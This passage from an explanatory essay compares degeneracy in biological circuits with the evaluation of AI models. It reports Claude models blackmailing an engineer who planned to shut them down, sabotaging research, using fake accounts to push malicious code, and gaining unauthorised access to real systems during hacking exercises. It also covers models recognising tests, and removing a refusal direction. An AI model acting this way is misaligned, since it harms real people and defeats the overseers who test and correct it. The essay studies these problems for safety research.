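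Finally, they could compare the effects of interventions that were not part of the training. If silencing certain neurons stops a real fly from grooming but leaves its walking intact, silencing the same neurons in the model should do the same. They could not run this test on the sphinx, because no neuron in its worm brain corresponds to a neuron in a fly.

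## The same problem in testing AI systems

Unlike a brain emulation, a large language model has no original to compare it with, so developers and outside testers rely heavily on behavioural evaluation, which judges a system only by its outputs for given inputs. They also want to know what the system will do in untested situations, which depends on its mechanism. Trained networks can get the same score through different mechanisms, much as crabs can produce the same rhythm with different conductances.

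### Networks with the same score

He and colleagues developed a theory of what experiments can establish, and they also trained 30 small recurrent networks with six hidden units each. Each network reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs, after every digit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 got every answer right.

To find the units that carry the running answer, He and colleagues swapped activity between two runs of the same network. Suppose the network receives 110 in one run, which has an even number of 1s, and 100 in the other, which has an odd number. The experimenter copies the activity of a few hidden units from the second run into the first, then continues the first run with 010. If those units carry the answer, the network will finish as though it had started with 100, and output "even" instead of "odd". The team tried every possible set of units to find the smallest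 one for which the swap succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

Language models show similar differences. GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI, has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The models had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer. Five models of the same design, which differed from one another only in their random training seed, needed two each. With a stricter threshold of 95 per cent, some of these five needed two heads and others three. All six models were between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent accurate.

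The counts can make a small difference look large, because a set that succeeds 89.9 per cent of the time misses the threshold and one that succeeds 90.1 per cent meets it. In one recurrent network, the count fell from four to three during training simply because a set of three units reached the threshold. The five models that differed only in seed also had the same count at the lower threshold. The score still does not determine the circuit, but these counts alone do not show that the circuits work in very different ways.

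Networks differ more clearly in a task that resembles the work of a central pattern generator. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms after a brief signal. Training rewarded only the frequency of the combined output, so each network could produce that frequency in any way. Some switches activated a different group of units. In others, the same units stayed active but their average activity shifted, which changed how fast they oscillated. Units could also change their timing relative to one another, so that some frequencies cancelled out in the combined output. For a given pair of rhythms, the mechanism varied from one training run to the next, but in all 20 networks the slowest rhythm had its own population of units.

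### What makes solutions more or less alike

Developers can influence how much their networks vary. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, including memory and rhythm generation. They stopped training each network at a similar error, then compared the networks' behaviour, dynamics and connection weights. For behaviour, they measured how much the networks' errors differed on trials longer than those in training. For dynamics, they compared how activity changed over time. Before comparing weights, they relabelled the units to find the closest match, because unit 7 in one network need not correspond to unit 7 in another.

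Training the networks on harder tasks made their dynamics and their behaviour on longer trials more alike, but made their weights less alike. Using larger networks or penalties that favour simpler patterns of connections reduced the variation in all three.

The first result supports the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways. But whether two solutions count as the same depends on the level of description. Two networks trained on a hard task may go through nearly the same sequence of activity with very different weights, just as two crabs may share a sequence of bursts but differ in their channels. The shared activity may be enough for an engineer who wants to know how a network solves the task, but not for one who wants to edit a particular weight in both networks.

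Training can also favour one solution so strongly that degeneracy is hard to see. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. The networks covered four scales of starting weights, with ten random seeds at each scale. All 40 stored the running total as a position along a line attractor. Qian and Pehlevan then trained further networks with a penalty for activity that resembled this solution. These networks also learned the task, but with oscillating activity and no line attractor.

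Agreement among 40 independent networks was therefore evidence about the solutions ordinary training tends to produce, not about what the task requires. *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) shows an example of this bias in a simpler memory task. Keeping the weights small favours a single pattern that sustains itself, while keeping the activity low favours a long chain of patterns that pass the signal along. Standard training from small starting weights produces the self-sustaining pattern.

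This helps anyone inferring a network's mechanism, because knowing how the network was trained rules out many solutions that its outputs would allow. Moore's limit on the number of states helped in the same way. But the inference depends on how well the training is understood, and a new training method may tend to produce different solutions.

### Equal test scores, unequal behaviour elsewhere

Machine learning researchers call a related problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) brought the term into wide use.

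In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. They then tested the copies on sentence pairs in which the subject and object swap places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

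The copies that failed seemed to compare the words in the two sentences and make little use of their order. This shortcut works well on the standard test, where sentences with the same words usually mean similar things. A test of word order separated the copies because the shortcut no longer reliably led to the right answer. Longer trials can also separate recurrent networks. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that such tests revealed differences between networks trained on the same task, and that the solutions fell into a handful of types.

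The difference between the BERT copies was also visible in their weights. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that used grammar and those that relied on shared words occupy separate basins, which are regions of low error with higher error between them. An investigator could therefore have sorted the copies into two groups by their weights, but would still have needed a test of word order or an understanding of what the weights did to learn which group would fail.

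### Training on the safety test

Safety testers look for misaligned behaviour, which goes against what a model's developers intend. In one set of fictional scenarios, an AI model has a strong goal and an opportunity to reach it by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes acted unethically in these tests.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to correct this. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios built like the test, using only answers in which the model behaved well. They then used answers that also explained the model's ethical reasons. In a third data set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, with no such temptation for the model itself. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour on tests of blackmail,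 research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, with reasons, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
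| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

On this test alone, the last two models would look equally safe, but the model trained to give advice behaved better on a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training on test-like cases can suppress the measured behaviour without much reducing misalignment in general. They considered this risky because it also makes the remaining misalignment harder to detect.

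Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. It had trained on scenarios like those in the test, where it almost never resorted to blackmail. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on test-like scenarios.

Degeneracy is a plausible explanation. Many settings of a model's weights would lower its score for blackmail, including settings that make it respond to superficial features of the scenario. Training on similar scenarios does little to rule those out. Advice about many kinds of dilemma resembles the test less, so a model that improves on both has probably learned something they share. Superficial features mattered in at least one test, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often if the AI in the story was not named Claude.

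The quality of the reasons mattered too. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude revised its advice to fit the company's statement of how Claude should behave, misbehaviour rose from about 1 to 19 per cent. However, the broader audit is itself a behavioural test, so although it shows that the improvement reached more situations, it cannot show that the model acts on the reasons it gives.

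Later training can reveal differences that a test missed. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, built two simple recurrent networks with identical activity and outputs. Noisy inputs did not distinguish them either. But when both networks began to learn a new task, their outputs diverged, and only one stopped improving for a while.

The toy model whose output is *a* × *b* shows how this can happen. In ordinary training, each parameter changes in proportion to its effect on the error. If the new target is *t*, the output changes at a rate of

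$$\frac{d(ab)}{d\tau} = (t-ab)\,(a^2+b^2)$$

where τ is training time. The settings (2, 6) and (3, 4) both give 12, but *a*² + *b*² is 40 for the first and 25 for the second, so the first starts to learn 1.6 times as fast. The settings (2, 6) and (6, 2) would still learn at the same rate, so this perturbation also leaves some ambiguity.

Language models can also respond differently to the same further training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the principles behind a set of behaviours, then gave both identical training in those behaviours. The models could end up with different values. The results of safety tests run before a round of training may therefore not hold afterwards.

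### Models that recognise a test

Some language models, unlike the crab's ganglion, apparently behave differently because they have worked out that someone is testing them. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and Anthropic looks for it in its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, an automated judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent.

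A model with a high figure for test awareness does not necessarily behave worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

How much evidence a clean test record provides depends heavily on the size of the effect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. The table compares this model with one that never misbehaves, after 100 tests without a failure.

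| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of a clean record | Increase in the odds for the safe model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003% | about 38,000 times |
| 90% | 37% | 2.7 times |
| All | 100% | none |

The second case is practical non-identifiability. More tests would help, and 1,000 clean results would be strong evidence. The third is exact non-identifiability, where no number of tests would help. A proof by He and colleagues shows that some behavioural tests provide no evidence about mechanism. The proof does not depend on any attempt to deceive, but a model that recognises every test would put its testers in the same position.

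Even when a model cannot tell that it is being tested, testers can try only a small sample of possible inputs. A model that misbehaves only after a particular phrase is like Moore's lamp that sticks at the 101st press. Knowing a limit on the number of possible states does not help with a language model, because one with billions of parameters has far too many.

Recent incidents show how hard it can be to explain good behaviour in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer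 to approve malicious code.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Better training could explain the improvement, and so could a greater ability to notice a test. Both explanations predict good results in tests that the models recognise, but they predict different behaviour elsewhere. Repeating the exercise would not settle the question unless the testers also changed how much it looked like a test.

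Believing that a situation is a test could also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Actions that are harmless in a simulation can damage real systems. Test awareness may therefore make a model look safer than it is in one kind of test and more dangerous in another.

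Developers have to combine such evidence into an overall judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across many situations in its models, and that the expected harm from misalignment limited to certain contexts was low. One limitation it listed was that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

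The independent evaluation group METR reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. Such a review can test Anthropic's reasoning, but it cannot independently check whether the models behave as the report describes.

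### Several explanations for one small network

An obvious remedy is to look inside the model. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network by finding the algorithm it carries out and the components that implement it. Because every weight is available, an investigator might expect to find only one explanation.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough to search almost completely. It had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such algorithms within the depth they considered.

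One common approach is to look for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. This search found 85 circuits. Interpreting every unit in each circuit as a simple logical operation gave an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. Another common approach is to start with a candidate algorithm and search for places in the network where changing the activity has exactly the effect that the algorithm predicts. This search tested two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, with 159 different placements in total.

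Several interpretations can fit the same recording of a unit with graded activity. Suppose the unit's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The unit computes OR if the investigator counts activity above 0.3 as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 0.7. The recording is complete and exact in both cases, and the ambiguity comes from translating activity into logic.

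As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, though the reduction levelled off after about four functions. Similarly, in the toy model, adding a second output, *a* + *b*, ruled out most of the settings that gave the right product.

These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection. Also, a circuit that works in isolation may not be the one the intact network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that account for the parts an explanation leaves out. They found that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

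They also question whether uniqueness is always necessary. If an engineer only needs to predict what a change to the network will do, any explanation that predicts it correctly may be good enough. For safety, whether it is good enough depends on the range of inputs its predictions cover. Two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree about an untested one, and engineers often look inside a network to learn how it will behave on inputs they haven't tested.

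### Claims that interventions can settle

He and colleagues had more success with narrower claims. They studied seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. A typical claim was that some set of at most three attention heads is enough to carry the answer in more than 90 per cent of cases. Before testing each claim, they recorded the claim, the sets of heads they would try and the number of interventions they expected to need. They then swapped the heads' activity between pairs of prompts until the evidence met a fixed standard.

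Of 223 claims, 220 were certified. Each took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and the number fell within the predicted range for 89 per cent of them. Every certified set also passed a separate check on new prompts.

The fixed standard matters because a quick estimate can easily mislead. When the team measured every candidate set on the same 100 prompts and picked any that seemed to pass, 38 per cent of the time they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, they still did so 16 per cent of the time.

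These results are compatible with those of Méloux and colleagues because the claims are different. A certificate that three heads are enough does not rule out another three that would also do, or identify the algorithm the heads carry out. The answer is sometimes unique at the coarser level of which heads are enough. In each of the five GPT-2 models that differed only in seed, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient.

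The method also works on a mechanism that matters for safety, the refusal of harmful requests. Earlier research had suggested that refusal in language models depends on a single direction, a particular pattern of activity across many units. In five models that refused between 65 and 91 per cent of harmful requests, He and colleagues certified such a direction with 120 to 200 interventions. When they removed it, the models refused at most 1.4 per cent. When they instead added a direction of this kind, the models refused almost all harmless requests. Measuring the refusal rate alone would not have shown how easily the behaviour could be removed.

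Showing that no smaller set of heads is enough is much harder than finding one set that is, because the investigator has to rule out every smaller set. Checking all the single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and checking all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. The smallest model has 336 heads, which form more than six million sets of three, and each set would need at least one intervention.

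Many of the most important safety claims have this form. "This model contains no mechanism that would make it deceive its users" covers every possible mechanism and every possible input. He and colleagues' certificates apply to a stated kind of component and a stated population of prompts, so they could support only parts of such a claim. The certificates were also tested on simple tasks, in models much smaller than the leading ones.

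### How far the crab is a guide

AI developers know every weight in their models, so they do not have to infer the parameters from the outputs, which is the problem that occupies most modellers of the crab's STG because the ganglion's conductances are unknown. Developers can also copy a model, return it to exactly the same state, change one number and run it again as often as they like.

Knowing the parameters leaves two other questions open: which higher-level description of the network is correct, and what the model will do with untried inputs. Méloux and colleagues show that even a complete set of weights may not settle the first. The weights determine the model's answer to each input, but there are too many inputs to run them all. Outsiders may also lack the access that makes AI systems easier to study. METR's reviewers, for instance, worked from the company's report and did not have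 the models' weights.

Conductances vary from crab to crab, so a result from one animal may not hold for the next. But all copies of a released model have the same weights, so a mechanism found in one copy is present in all. Differences between crabs are more like differences between training runs, and an explanation of one version of a model may not hold for the next.

The ganglion is easier to study than a language model in one respect, because a physiologist can find the LP neuron in any crab. A model's heads and units have no such established identities. Researchers who compare two models must first work out which parts correspond, if any do.

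AI models differ from neural circuits most in how they come to pass their tests. A crab's circuit has to move food through a stomach, and physiologists' tests played no part in shaping it. Developers train AI models on their outputs and may keep adjusting a model, or choose among several versions, until one passes. A model trained on scenarios like the safety test poses the same difficulty as the digital sphinx, which had been trained to walk, and the model may also be able to tell the test from real use.

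An experimenter with access to a model's weights can partly check whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. They can run the model twice on the same task, suppress the internal activity that seems to represent "this is a test" in one run, and compare the results. If the model behaves worse with that activity suppressed, the ordinary test result was too favourable. If nothing changes, the model may behave consistently, or it may have other ways of recognising a test that the experimenter did not suppress.
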